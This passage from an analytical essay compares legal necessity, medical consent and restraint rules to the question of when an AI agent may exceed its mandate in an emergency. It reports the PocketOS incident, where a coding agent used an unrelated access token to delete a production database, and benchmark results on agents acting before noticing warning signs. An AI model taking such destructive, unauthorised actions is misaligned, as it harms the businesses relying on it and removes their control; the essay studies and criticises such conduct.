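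The court also said that a state relying on necessity is not the sole judge of whether it has met the conditions. States apply the test to themselves first, because nobody else can when a crisis begins, but their conclusion isn't binding.

### Limits on public power

Courts use a similar test when a government restricts someone's rights. In *Bank Mellat v. HM Treasury* (2013), the UK Supreme Court considered four questions:

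1. Is the aim important enough to justify limiting a fundamental right?
2. Is the measure rationally connected to the aim?
3. Could a less intrusive measure have been used without unacceptably compromising the aim?
4. Do the measure's effects on people's rights outweigh its likely benefit?

The Treasury had barred British financial firms from dealing with Bank Mellat, an Iranian bank, because of concerns about Iran's nuclear programme. The court struck the order down. Most of the judges thought the Treasury had not justified singling out one bank when others posed a similar risk. A majority also held that it should have let Bank Mellat respond before making the order.

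The second question, whether the act will work, is easy to overlook in an emergency, when people tend to argue about whether the act is too drastic. If an intruder has already taken over five servers, disconnecting one of them may achieve nothing. An act that achieves nothing also fails the proportionality condition, since it does some harm and averts none, but it's simpler to ask about effectiveness first.

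The US has an even more demanding test for some restrictions on religion. In *Holt v. Hobbs* (2015), a Muslim prisoner in Arkansas wanted to grow a half-inch beard. The prison system banned nearly all beards, saying they could hide contraband and let prisoners change their appearance. Federal law required the prison system to show that the ban was the least restrictive means of serving a compelling interest. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously for the prisoner, reasoning that guards could search a short beard as they searched hair and clothing, and that the prison could photograph inmates with and without beards. Many other prison systems allowed such beards, and Arkansas couldn't adequately explain why it was different.

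The comparison with other prisons is a useful check on any claim that there was no alternative. A reviewer can similarly ask how other agents or human operators have handled the same kind of alert. If most of them contained the threat without disabling accounts, an agent that disabled one needs to explain how its situation differed.

Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* that a website should restrict a user's AI agent only to address a concrete harm, and only by the least restrictive means available. This rule would limit what websites may do, but would not permit an agent to evade a block it considers excessive.

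The public-law tests can help an overstepping agent compare its options, but passing them would not give it authority. The Treasury and the prison generally had power to make rules, and the courts were asking whether they had used it properly, whereas an overstepping agent has no such power.

### How the tests differ

The table compares the tests on three points that a company would have to settle in its own rule.

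| Test | Who must prove that no milder option existed? | How effective must a milder option be? | Does having caused the emergency bar the plea? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency of necessity | The person who exceeded their instructions | Asking counts if it is practicable; waiting counts if the property will keep | The cases above do not settle this |
| Model Penal Code | The prosecution must disprove necessity once there is some evidence for it | Section 3.02 sets no level | Only for crimes of recklessness or negligence, to match the defendant's fault |
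| Canadian criminal law | The prosecution, on the same terms | Reasonable and realistic, though possibly hard to bear | Fault alone does not, but failing to avoid a clearly foreseeable peril does |
| *Bailey* | The defendant must offer evidence before the jury can consider the plea | It must offer a reasonable, legal chance to avoid the harm | Not at issue |
| Article 25 | The state that broke its obligation | It must safeguard the interest, but may cost more or be less convenient | Yes, if the state contributed substantially |
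| *Bank Mellat* | The government | It must not unacceptably compromise the aim | No separate bar |
| *Holt* | The government | It must serve the government's compelling interest | No separate bar |

The Model Penal Code's self-defence rules are more specific about how effective an alternative must be. Someone facing a deadly attack generally has to retreat before using deadly force, but only if they know they can do so "with complete safety", so a retreat that would probably work doesn't count. But that rule protects a person's life against an attacker, and an AI agent protecting files has a much weaker case for refusing a less drastic option that would probably succeed.

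The burden of proof matters most when there is little evidence. Suppose an agent disabled an employee's account during an attack, and nobody can tell whether ending the employee's current session would have been enough. The overstep is justified if the agent's critics have to prove that the milder option would have worked, but unjustified if its defenders have to prove that it would have failed.

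In criminal trials, the prosecution bears most of this burden because a mistaken conviction could send an innocent person to prison. That reason doesn't apply to software, which doesn't face prison. In *Holt*, the government bears the burden partly because it imposed the restriction and is best placed to explain it. An agent similarly chose the act and had the evidence in front of it, so the burden should fall on the agent's side, which in practice means the company that deploys it or the developer. The reviewer should treat the overstep as unjustified unless logs that the agent can't alter show why the milder options were inadequate.

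One objection to the rule is that emergencies leave poor records, so an agent that acted well will sometimes be found at fault. This is a real drawback, but the usual consequence would be narrower permissions or changed instructions. An agent can also log its options far faster than a person could.

### Emergencies the agent caused

Suppose the night agent restarts a file service, as its mandate allows, and the restart causes a malicious program to spread to three more servers. The mandate does not allow the agent to disconnect the servers. Under Article 25, a state that has contributed substantially to its own emergency cannot plead necessity. Delaware's statute, reproduced in Pocket Law's *Justification — Choice of evils*, similarly requires that the situation arise "through no fault of the defendant".

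A strict bar would make the company lose more data here because its agent had already made one mistake, even though the limits are supposed to protect the company. The bar makes more sense between states, where a government might let a crisis develop and then use it as a pretext for leaving a treaty.

Canadian courts have been more lenient. The smugglers in Perka could plead necessity even though they were on a criminal voyage, and according to the summary of that judgment quoted by the Provincial Court of Nova Scotia, negligence does not rule out the excuse. But the Supreme Court of Canada added in Latimer that people cannot claim immediate peril if they clearly should have foreseen and avoided it. The two statements are compatible if what matters is how obvious the danger was beforehand. Smugglers know that ships can break down, but they may have no particular reason to expect to run aground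 in Canada.

The Model Penal Code's rule looks like the best one for AI agents, because it separates the response from the fault that made the response necessary. The night agent could disconnect the servers if all the usual conditions were met, and the reviewer would still fault it for the careless restart. The Code is stricter about duress, where someone who recklessly got into a situation where threats were probable loses the defence entirely.

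An exception is needed for agents that create the emergency by delaying. If an agent sees a problem at noon, says nothing, and acts alone at midnight, it should not be able to justify this by saying the office was empty. *Springer* supports this, since the railway lost because it did not ask the owner for instructions when the ship came in. The exception should also cover an agent that provokes a crisis to gain authority, although its motive would be difficult to prove.

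### Using a legal test before acting

Courts mostly apply these tests after the act is over, and the judges have no stake in it. They can hear from both sides and spend months examining a decision the defendant made in a minute. An AI agent would apply the same tests to an act it was about to take, using evidence it had gathered itself. If it is already inclined to intervene, words like "reasonable" and "necessary" are vague enough to let it conclude that intervening is permitted. Some legal procedures do require a neutral judge's approval beforehand, as when police apply for a wiretap, but an emergency may not leave enough time for them.

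A necessity test can guide people's decisions before a court reviews them. Emergency workers use it this way all the time. A firefighter decides whether to break down a door without waiting for a court, and a paramedic may have to decide whether to treat someone who can't consent. Ordinary people also apply the test in advance. Pleau had to decide whether to drive, and the railway's staff had to decide what to do with the tomatoes.

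This reply rebuts the claim that nobody should ever apply a necessity test to their own future acts, but it is a weaker argument for letting AI agents apply one. A firefighter who breaks down a door is usually doing what the fire service hired them to do, so the act isn't an overstep. The Model Penal Code covers such cases in a separate section on public duties, which applies to conduct that the law defining an officer's functions requires or authorizes. An overstepping agent is more like a bystander or a railway clerk, and courts rarely accept a necessity defense from such people.

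Emergency workers are also trained for a limited range of situations and can usually radio a supervisor. Unlike software, they may have to answer personally for a bad decision. Training a model to avoid unjustified oversteps is only a partial substitute for that accountability, because the training may not carry over to an emergency that nobody anticipated. Thousands of companies may also use copies of one model, so an error in how it applies the word "necessary" can recur wherever a similar alert appears, affecting far more people than one paramedic's poor judgment would.

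A further problem with applying the Canadian version of the defence to AI is that it forgives people because instincts of self-preservation or altruism can overwhelm them in an emergency. There is little reason to extend that forgiveness to a software agent, whose developers could have trained it to wait. The Model Penal Code instead allows an act because it prevents a greater harm, which could be equally true when an AI agent does it. A company that wants to permit some oversteps should therefore borrow the Code's idea of justification and use the Canadian cases mainly as guidance on alternatives.

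The Code also has a rule for devices that protect property while the owner is away. Such a device must not be designed to cause death or serious injury, or be known to create a substantial risk of either. Its use must also be reasonable in the circumstances, and it must either be customary or come with a warning to likely intruders. A person defending the same property in person may sometimes use deadly force, for example against an armed robber, but a device may never be designed to use it. The analogy to AI agents is loose, because an agent can assess a situation far better than a mechanical trap. Still, the Code sets a fixed limit on what a device may do rather than relying on a necessity test alone. A company could likewise let its agent disconnect a server in an emergency but forbid it to delete data, however strong the agent's case for deletion seems.

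## Exceeding consent and using restraint in medicine

Surgeons sometimes face much the same problem as the agent watching the company's servers. During an operation the patient agreed to, the surgeon finds something else wrong, but the patient is unconscious and no one else can authorize more treatment.

### Could the decision have waited?

In *Marshall v. Curry* (1933), a surgeon in Nova Scotia was repairing a man's hernia when he found a grossly diseased testicle. He thought it threatened the patient's life and health, so he removed it. The patient sued for battery (touching someone without consent) and lost, because the court considered the removal necessary.

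In *Murray v. McMurchy* (1949), a doctor in British Columbia was performing a caesarean section when he found fibroid tumours in the patient's uterus. He thought they would make another pregnancy dangerous, so he tied her fallopian tubes, which sterilized her. She sued and won. According to Ruchi's case note, the patient's husband had signed a general consent form, but this did not authorize the sterilization. The court awarded her $3,000 and no punitive damages, since the doctor had meant well.

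The test is whether the decision could have waited until the patient woke up. The fibroids posed no immediate danger, so she could have heard about them then and decided for herself, even if the doctor was right about them.

If a surgeon waits for consent, the patient may need a second operation. The Supreme Court of India discussed both Canadian cases in a 2008 judgment, available on the legal database Indian Kanoon. The case concerned a woman who had agreed to a diagnostic procedure and whose doctor removed her uterus and ovaries. The court held that a surgeon may go ahead without consent only if delay would be unreasonable, not merely inconvenient. It doesn't matter that the patient would probably have agreed or that acting at once would spare her the pain and expense of another operation.

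Wheeler, in *The ear, the tube, and the testis*, similarly advises doctors at an English hospital to leave an unexpected problem alone if it can safely wait for another day and another anaesthetic. Wheeler also describes a case from 1905, in which Mrs Mohr had agreed to surgery on her right ear. Once she was under anaesthetic, the surgeon found that her left ear was in worse condition and operated on that one instead. She won damages because the operation on her left ear was not urgent.

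*Marshall* itself might not pass a strict version of this test. The patient would presumably have woken within hours, and a diseased testicle may well be safe to leave that long. The court seems to have given the surgeon some benefit of the doubt about how fast the danger was growing.

The night agent has to judge whether the decision can wait until an engineer answers. If ransomware is spreading from one server to the next, it probably can't. But suppose the agent, while disconnecting a server, notices outdated software that might let in another intruder next month. It should report the software rather than update it, even though updating it while the server is offline would be convenient, as the sterilization was.

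### Lord Goff's conditions

In *Re F* (1989), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that it could be lawful to sterilize a woman with a serious mental disability, as her doctors wanted to do. Unlike a patient under anaesthetic, she would not become able to consent. Lord Goff's speech, printed in the All England Law Reports (1989), contains the best-known statement of when people may treat someone who cannot consent.

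Lord Goff took two conditions from the old cases on agency of necessity, including the one about the Romanian buyer's furs. It must be impracticable to communicate with the assisted person, and the action must be what a reasonable person would do in the assisted person's best interests. He also ruled out "officious" intervention, which means intervening when a more appropriate person is available and willing to act, or against the assisted person's known wishes, so far as they can rationally form them.

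The rule about a more appropriate person extends the five conditions of the least-drastic-means requirement, which cover whether the agent can reach its principal or a named contact. Suppose it can reach neither, but the firm that hosts the company's servers has an emergency team that is already isolating the infected server. The agent should then leave the job to that team.

How much an intervener may do depends on how long the person will be unable to decide. A surgeon treating someone knocked unconscious in an accident should do no more than is reasonably required before the patient wakes. When the incapacity is permanent, there is no point in waiting, and carers may do much more than respond to emergencies, including dental work and putting the person to bed. According to Lord Goff, doctors giving such treatment need only act in the patient's best interests, by the standards of a responsible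 body of medical opinion. He rejected the view that they must show the treatment to be necessary.

When an AI agent can't reach its principal, the principal is usually only temporarily unavailable, perhaps asleep or in a meeting, so the rule for temporary incapacity fits. An agent that treats an unanswered page as permission to do whatever is best for the company is acting as if the principal will never be available again.

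Lord Goff thought sterilization called for extra care because it is irreversible, it interferes with healthy organs, and doctors often disagree about it. American courts had also feared that institutions might sterilize patients for administrative convenience. As a matter of practice, therefore, he thought doctors should first ask a court to confirm that the operation is in the patient's best interests, at a hearing where someone independent represents her. A company that bans its agent from deleting data could likewise allow deletions that someone has approved beforehand.

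### Acting against known wishes

Respecting a patient's known wishes can put the patient in serious danger. *Malette v. Shulman*, decided by the Ontario Court of Appeal in 1990, concerned Georgette Malette, whom an ambulance had brought to hospital unconscious and bleeding heavily after a head-on collision. A nurse found a signed card in her purse on which Malette, a Jehovah's Witness, refused blood under any circumstances but accepted substitutes such as Ringer's lactate, a fluid that restores blood volume. David Shulman, the doctor on duty, had already ordered that fluid, but when her blood pressure fell sharply, he gave her blood.

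She recovered and sued. The trial judge found that Shulman had acted competently and with good motives, and that he may well have saved her life. Shulman still had to pay her $20,000 for battery, and he lost his appeal.

The doctor said he doubted the card because Malette might have changed her religion since signing it, signed it under pressure from her family, or not understood the risks. He also said she might have changed her mind if a doctor had told her she was about to die. The courts accepted that these doubts were honest but found no evidence for any of them.

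An AI agent could raise doubts like these about almost any instruction. If it was told never to take the payment system offline, it could reason that whoever gave the instruction might not have foreseen such a severe attack, or might have since left the company. A reviewer should ask what evidence the agent had that the instruction no longer applied, and treat the instruction as still binding if it had none.

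Malette was protecting control of her own body, which matters far more than a company's control of its servers, so the analogy could make the agent's duty seem more serious than it is. But the company also risks much less when the agent follows its instruction as given, because it can change a mistaken instruction the next day.

### The Mental Capacity Act

In England and Wales, section 5 of the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, reproduced in Mental Health Law Online's *MCA 2005 s5*, protects people who care for or treat someone from being sued or prosecuted for acting without consent. The protection applies only if they first take reasonable steps to establish whether the person lacks the capacity to decide. They must also reasonably believe that the person lacks it and that the act is in the person's best interests.

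Section 1(6) contains the least restrictive principle, under which a carer must consider, before acting, whether a less restrictive course could achieve the purpose "as effectively". The carer doesn't have to choose that course, and the Medical Protection Society's *MCA general principles* advises doctors that a patient's best interests will sometimes require something more restrictive.

The words "as effectively" also let a carer dismiss any option that works slightly less well. Locking a confused man's front door will nearly always keep him off the road more reliably than an alarm that wakes his daughter. An AI agent could justify almost anything with the same reasoning, since the drastic option tends to be at least a little more certain to work. The least-drastic-means requirement avoids this problem by using the word "adequately", so a milder option only has to work well enough.

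Section 6 sets stricter conditions for restraint, which includes any restriction of a person's movement, even if the person doesn't resist. The carer must reasonably believe that restraint is necessary to prevent harm to the person, and the restraint must be proportionate to the likelihood and seriousness of that harm. The official notes to the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* give pulling someone away from a road and sedating someone for treatment as examples. According to the notes, the carer must use the minimum level of restraint and reduce it if the risk falls. By that standard, an agent that has cut off a whole office network should restore most of it as soon as it learns that the intruder is on only one machine.

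Under the same section, a carer may not override a valid decision by someone the person has appointed or by a court-appointed deputy. But while a court considers a dispute over such a decision, the carer may still give life-sustaining treatment or do what is needed to prevent a serious deterioration. This exception keeps the patient alive long enough for someone with authority, rather than the carer, to settle the dispute.

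### Who has to look for alternatives

Less restrictive options are of little use unless someone has to look for them, and in *Lake v. Cameron* (1966) the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, gave that duty to the government. A policeman had found Catherine Lake, aged 60, wandering the streets in 1962. She had a brain disease associated with ageing, and a court committed her to Saint Elizabeths, a mental hospital with about 8,000 patients. A psychiatrist, who did not object to her living in a nursing home, testified that she was no danger to others. The trial judge refused to release her but said she could apply again if she could show that another place would care for her.

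The appeals court ruled five to four that she shouldn't have to show this. Lake had no way to find out what services existed, whereas the government knew or could find out. The judges sent the case back with a list of possibilities, including visiting nurses, day care, foster care, and an identity card so that the police could take her home. They also held that, when an ill person endangers only herself, the state should take away no more liberty than it needs to protect her.

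Judge Burger, dissenting, thought that a court was the wrong body to survey the city's social services and that a person challenging her confinement should have to prove that something better was available. He called releasing Lake with an identity tag "unmitigated folly" because people had molested her when she wandered before.

Lake stayed in Saint Elizabeths after the search. In *Lake v. Cameron* (1967), a judge of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia found that she needed constant supervision, which ruled out the card, the visiting nurses and the day care. The only alternative was another closed institution, and witnesses knew of none that would take her and could be paid for with public funds. A welfare official testified that patients with similar diagnoses were living in nursing and foster homes at public expense, but the judge gave this little weight because the official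 had not considered Lake's particular needs.

The first judgment, like *Holt*, supports putting the burden of proof on the AI agent's side. But the second shows how little a search for milder options may achieve. At the earlier hearing, the psychiatrist said that Lake needed "attention" rather than constant medical supervision. Once the judge decided that the aim was constant supervision of any sort, almost nothing on the list could meet it. Similarly, if the night agent decides its aim is to make certain the intruder can't reach another file, it will probably conclude that it has to shut everything down.

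### The hospital restraint rule

American hospitals that take part in Medicare, the government insurance programme mainly for older people, must follow a detailed rule on restraining patients or secluding them in a room. The rule, 42 CFR 482.13(e), works as follows when a patient is violent or self-destructive:

1. Staff may use restraint or seclusion only to protect someone's immediate physical safety, and never as coercion, discipline, convenience or retaliation.
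2. They must have determined that less restrictive measures would not work, and must then use the least restrictive method that will.
3. A physician or other licensed practitioner must order it. In an emergency, staff may start first but must get the order within minutes. Nobody may write a standing order for use whenever staff see fit.
4. Within one hour of the start, a physician, another licensed practitioner or a specially trained nurse must examine the patient in person and consider whether to continue.
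5. A nurse who does the examination must consult the responsible physician or practitioner as soon as possible.
6. The order expires after four hours for an adult, two hours for a patient aged 9 to 17, and one hour for a younger child. A practitioner may renew it for up to 24 hours in total, and must then see the patient before writing a new one.
7. Staff must stop at the earliest possible time, even if the order has hours left to run.

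Staff must also record the patient's behaviour, the reasons for the restraint, and any less restrictive measures they tried, according to American Nurse's *Understanding the new standards for patient restraint and seclusion*.

The Federal Register (2006) lists comments objecting to the one-hour examination and others asking for a telephone consultation with a nurse on the spot. The government compromised by letting trained nurses do the examination, but under the *Interpretive Guidelines §482.13(e)(12)(i)* it must still happen in person. The State of Michigan's *Seclusion and Restraint* (2020) notes that federal rules require the examination no matter how short the restraint was. This is sensible, because staff could otherwise avoid scrutiny by releasing the patient after 50 minutes. An agent that disconnects a server and restores it five minutes later should likewise have to report what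 it did.

### Whether such rules reduce restraint

The use of restraint has fallen a great deal in some hospitals, but it is hard to say how much the rules contributed. *Pennsylvania State Hospital System's Seclusion and Restraint Reduction Program* (Smith, Davis and colleagues, 2005) covers nine state hospitals from 1990 to 2000. Episodes of seclusion fell from 4.2 to 0.3 per 1,000 patient-days, and episodes of mechanical restraint from 3.5 to 1.2. Most of this period came before the first version of the federal rule in 1999. The hospitals changed their own policies, but they also improved staffing, set up response teams and began using newer drugs.

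*Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of Reducing Seclusion and Restraint in Secured Care of Men With Schizophrenia* (Putkonen et al., 2013) compared four wards in a Finnish hospital, two of which adopted a programme that included staff training, closer use of data, and reviews after each incident. The share of patient-days with seclusion, restraint or room observation fell from 30% to 15% on those wards, and from 25% to 19% on the other two. All four wards were under the same law, so the law can't explain the difference. Four wards are too few to be sure of the size of the effect, but the trial suggests that staff need practical support to follow a least-restrictive rule.

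Enforcement is a separate weakness. According to the trade newsletter article *Restraint and seclusion*, American hospitals failed to report 44 of 104 documented deaths related to restraint and seclusion. If hospitals leave out deaths, a record of the "less restrictive measures attempted" may also be unreliable when the people who used the restraint write it.

### Overriding choice in public health

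Public health officials have a different problem, since most of the people they restrict are perfectly able to decide for themselves. Childress and colleagues (2002), in *Public Health Ethics*, propose five conditions for overriding individual choice or another moral consideration, such as privacy:

- **Effectiveness:** the measure is likely to protect public health.
- **Proportionality:** its probable benefits outweigh what it overrides.
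- **Necessity:** no less troubling approach would achieve the aim.
- **Least infringement:** officials carry out the chosen measure in the least intrusive way.
- **Public justification:** officials explain their reasons to the people affected.

Paying tuberculosis patients to finish their treatment, for example, takes priority over detaining them until they do, and anyone who favours detention has to show why it is necessary. Even when detention is necessary, the least infringement condition still applies to how long it lasts and who learns of the diagnosis. This is easy to forget once the main decision has been made. An agent that is right to disable an employee's account can still violate the condition by telling the whole company whose account it was.

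The Nuffield Council on Bioethics, a British advisory body, ranked public health measures by intrusiveness in *Public Health: Ethical Issues* (2007). Higher rungs on its "intervention ladder" need stronger justification. The lowest rung is doing nothing or only monitoring the situation. Above that come providing information, enabling choice (for instance with free help to stop smoking), changing the default option, offering incentives, imposing disincentives such as tobacco taxes, restricting choice, and finally eliminating it, as in compulsory isolation.

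Griffiths and West (2015), in *A balanced intervention ladder*, object that this treats doing nothing as neutral, as though every intervention reduced freedom and inaction never did. Someone who wants to stop smoking and gets help has more control over their life than before. Griffiths and West therefore suggest a ladder with rungs above and below zero, so that increasing people's autonomy counts in a measure's favour.

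The objection is right about the consequences of inaction, including for AI agents. If the night agent does nothing, the company loses files, and a reviewer should count that loss. But the harm from inaction does not determine the agent's authority. A government that does nothing about smoking has made a decision it was entitled to make, whereas an agent that waits leaves the decision with the company. Waiting is therefore a reasonable starting point for an agent, even though it can cause harm. If the company has told the agent to page staff about intrusions, however, the agent fails to do its job by staying silent.

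### What carries over to an AI agent

Medicine gives clinicians a good deal of discretion, but with safeguards that most AI agents lack. Like firefighters and paramedics, surgeons are trained and may have to answer personally for a bad decision, as Shulman did in court. They can also lose their licence, and they work alongside nurses and an anaesthetist who can object, while an agent may work with nobody watching.

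The legal standard is also hard to apply to agents. Courts can ask whether a responsible body of doctors would have supported a treatment because the medical profession has settled practices and a literature, but no such profession exists for agents. A reviewer could compare the night agent with human incident responders, but those responders often know things about the business that the agent doesn't, and they usually have authority to disconnect a server.

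Several medical rules depend much less on who is acting. An agent can check whether a decision could wait until its principal answers, and it can obey an explicit refusal without clinical judgment. The requirement to stop at the earliest possible time is no harder to impose on an agent than on a nurse.

The restraint rule's time limits need more adjustment for agents. An hour is short for a patient in a locked room, but an agent can take thousands of actions in that time, so a human should check much sooner, or after a set number of actions. Automatic expiry is also safer in a hospital, where staff release the patient when a restraint order runs out unless someone renews it. If a server automatically reconnects when an agent's permission to isolate it runs out, the ransomware may start spreading again. The agent's power to take further action should expire, but the server should stay disconnected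 and the pages should continue until someone answers.

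## Listing the milder options

Whether an act seems necessary depends on which alternatives the agent considers. Suppose the agent watching the company's servers considers only disconnecting the infected server and doing nothing. Disconnecting it looks necessary, since doing nothing would let the ransomware spread. But if the agent also considers calling the second engineer, whose number is in the staff directory, it may not need to disconnect anything. An agent can judge every option on its list correctly and still get the wrong answer because it left out a milder one that would have worked.

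Reviewers find such omissions hard to catch. A reviewer can use the logs to check the agent's claim that a backup would not have stopped the encryption, but if the agent never thought of the second engineer, the reviewer has to think of her independently. Missing options are easier to notice when every list follows the same order.

### The procedure

Before it oversteps, an agent should:

1. State the harm and how soon it will happen, without naming a remedy.
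2. List what its mandate already allows it to do about the harm.
3. Consider waiting, and estimate what that would cost.
4. Consider asking the principal, by a second route if the first has failed.
5. Consider asking someone else who has authority over the matter.
6. Consider stopping its own work.
7. List steps outside the mandate that are partial or reversible.
8. Write down, for each option it rejects, why that option would fail in this case.

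"An intruder is encrypting files and will probably reach the customer database within 20 minutes" is a better statement of the harm than "The server has to come off the network," which allows only one response. The first statement also gives the agent a deadline to plan around. An agent can also exclude milder options by setting its goal too high, much as the demand for constant supervision ruled out nearly every alternative for Catherine Lake.

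Most of the options on the list need no new authority. If backing up the database and calling the second engineer would together avert the harm well enough, the agent can stay within its limits and stop searching. It should consider such combinations because measures that are inadequate alone may be adequate together. Waiting needs its own entry because people easily confuse it with doing nothing. An agent that gives an engineer ten minutes to ring back is still reading the logs and can act sooner if the attack speeds up. Stopping matters most when the agent's own work is contributing to the harm, for example when its restarts are spreading the malicious program.

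Asking someone else is a milder option only if that person can decide on the company's behalf, such as a backup contact or the manager responsible for the servers. Telling a journalist or a regulator, who can't make that decision, about the company's affairs would itself be a drastic step.

If none of this is enough, the agent should look for a smaller overstep than the one it is considering. It might end an employee's current session instead of disabling the account, or block traffic between two servers instead of disconnecting one of them completely.

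### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car-rental firms use to manage bookings. On Friday 24 April 2026, the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in the company's staging environment, which developers use for testing. The founder, Jer Crane, describes what happened next in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. The agent found that some credentials didn't match and decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. This required an access token, a kind of password for software. The agent searched for one and found it in a file unrelated to the job.

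PocketOS had created that token to manage its web domains, but the token worked for everything in the account. Railway, the hosting company, did offer narrower tokens but hadn't made clear which kind to choose, according to Abdelwahab in the company's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The agent sent a single command, and nine seconds later the production database was gone, apparently along with its recent backups. The next morning, the rental firms had no record of the customers who arrived to collect cars.

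Railway eventually recovered all the data. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, puts the disruption at 30 hours. The deletion still doesn't count as a reversible step on the list, because the command had no undo function at the time and nothing suggests that the agent knew of another way to recover the data.

The deletion fails the least-drastic-means requirement before anyone draws up a list, since a credential problem in a test environment is not a serious and imminent harm. But the case shows how many options an agent can miss. The following were open to it when the credentials failed to match:

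| Option | What the agent could have done | Was there a reason to reject it? |
|---|---|---|
| Stay within the mandate | Compare the credentials in the staging settings and read Railway's documentation | None is apparent |
| Wait | Leave the job unfinished | Crane mentions no deadline |
| Ask the principal | Tell the developer about the mismatch | Probably not, since Crane was contacting Railway's chief executive within ten minutes of the deletion |
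| Ask someone else | Try another person who managed the hosting account | Only if there was no such person |
| Stop | End the job and report what had blocked it | None is apparent |
| Take a partial or reversible step | Copy the volume before deleting it, or set up a new one beside it | Both probably needed access that the agent had not been given, so they would also have been oversteps, though much milder |

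Asking would also have allowed a safer deletion. If Crane had agreed to delete the volume, he could have done it through Railway's dashboard, where users had 48 hours to undo a deletion. The agent used a different route that had no such delay. Railway has since extended the 48-hour period to deletions by software (*Undoable volume deletes*, 2026). Companies can therefore create milder options as well as tell agents to look for them.

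The agent seems to have gone wrong at the first step, when it treated a credential mismatch as a volume that needed deleting. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment, and that it should have asked first or found a non-destructive solution. A model's later explanation may not describe what caused its action. Still, the reply included two of the options in the table, so the model could evidently produce them when asked.

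### Wiretap applications

American investigators who want to tap a phone must explain in writing whether they have tried other methods without success, or why those methods reasonably appear unlikely to succeed or too dangerous. This requirement is in 18 U.S.C. 2518(1)(c), part of a 1968 act. The judge must find that the facts support the explanation before approving the wiretap.

The Ninth Circuit's *United States v. Blackmon* (2001) shows how such a statement can go wrong. The FBI had investigated a suspected drug dealer, Maurice Miller, for about six months with informants, surveillance and controlled purchases before it applied to tap his phone. When it later applied to tap phones used by Rodney Blackmon, who lived in the same Los Angeles housing project, it copied the section on necessity almost word for word. It stated that surveillance of Blackmon and his associates had been "compromised"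 several times, although the court found that no attempt to watch Blackmon had failed. It also stated that the informants had limited knowledge, but they had known Blackmon for over ten years and one had seen him cooking cocaine.

After setting these statements aside, the court found only remarks that would be true of most drug investigations, such as that a pen register, which records the numbers a phone connects to, doesn't reveal who is talking or why. The judges ruled two to one that the wiretap evidence was inadmissible and reversed Blackmon's conviction, for which he had been sentenced to nearly 22 years. The dissenting judge thought the disputed statements were accurate and pointed out that the application disclosed nearly all the facts the majority held against it. Blackmon's gang posted lookouts with walkie-talkies, which made surveillance extremely difficult.

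The majority also objected to the investigation's aim. The FBI wanted to identify everyone in the drug ring and convict them for their full involvement, which no ordinary method was likely to achieve. The judges doubted that a wiretap could either, and warned that the government could not set its aims so broadly as to "manufacture necessity in all circumstances". This is a good reason to make an agent state the harm narrowly before it considers options.

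An AI agent can produce boilerplate even more easily than the FBI can. "The engineer may not answer in time" is true whenever anyone pages an engineer. A much more useful entry would record that the agent paged the on-call engineer at 3:02 and 3:07, called the backup contact at 3:09, and still had no answer at 3:15, when files on a second server began to change. A reviewer can test an entry by asking whether it would still be true if pasted into the record of a different incident. The company can list the options beforehand in an incident manual, but the agent has to write its reasons for rejecting them from scratch each time.

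Judges almost never turn down a wiretap application. According to official figures for 2005, 2013, 2014 and 2015, they authorized 13,051 wiretaps and refused three. They refused one each in 2005, 2013 and 2014, and none of the 4,148 requested in 2015. These totals combine the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Wiretap Report 2005* with later figures in Courthouse News, infoDOCKET's *Surveillance Data 2014 Wiretap Report Released by US Courts* (2015) and The Washington Times (2016). Wiretaps have since become less common. The Administrative Office's *Wiretap Report 2025* lists 1,735.

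So few refusals could mean that investigators apply only when they have a strong case, or that judges send weak applications back for more work. But they could also mean that judges don't examine applications closely. One judge approved the Blackmon application and another declined to exclude the evidence it produced. Those decisions were overturned only after someone facing decades in prison appealed. A written list is probably most useful when its reader has a reason to look for the missing option. A company that has a second model approve its agent's lists should at least check how often that model rejects them.

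### Whether models look for alternatives

Models are good at inventing alternatives when someone asks for them. In *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?*, Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026) had people and models write two more options for moral dilemmas that came with two. One had to be a compromise, and the other had to reframe the conflict, for example by bringing in someone the dilemma had left out. In head-to-head comparisons of the compromises, each of three models won 57% or 58% of the time overall, while the human writers, who had graduate degrees or were studying for them, won 29% of the time.

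The models' lead was less consistent on feasibility. This matters because even an ingenious alternative doesn't make the drastic act less necessary if it can't be carried out. GPT-5 wrote the most popular reframed options, winning 67.7% of comparisons overall, but on feasibility it won 43.8%, about the same as the human writers (43.0%). Qwen 3.5 did worse, at 33.8%. Nobody tried out any of the options.

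Adding options changed what people and models chose. In about 60% of the dilemmas, most people chose one of the two added options. The 15 models chose an added option 41% of the time when a person had written it and 82% of the time when GPT-5 had, but the two groups used different dilemmas, so these figures aren't directly comparable. The exception was dilemmas about safety and security, where the added options were rarely chosen. These dilemmas are the closest to the emergencies that matter here, and an agent may also ignore the milder options on its list when a situation looks dangerous.

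The participants in that study knew they were supposed to write alternatives, but an agent in the middle of a job has to notice for itself that it should pause. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks. In each pair, the agent should complete one task but refuse or ask about the other because of a small change. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both right in only 59.5% of pairs. In tasks where the warning sign appeared only during the task, 74% of the failures came after the agent had already seen it in a tool's output.

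The models weren't noticeably more careful when more was at stake. They correctly held back in 58.5% of the tasks that would have changed something and 61.8% of those that only called for a report. Liu and colleagues also describe a request to cancel a flight and rebook, with contradictory rebooking instructions. Seven models cancelled the flight first and noticed the contradiction afterwards. An agent must therefore list the milder options before the first step it can't undo, which may come well before the step that looks dangerous.

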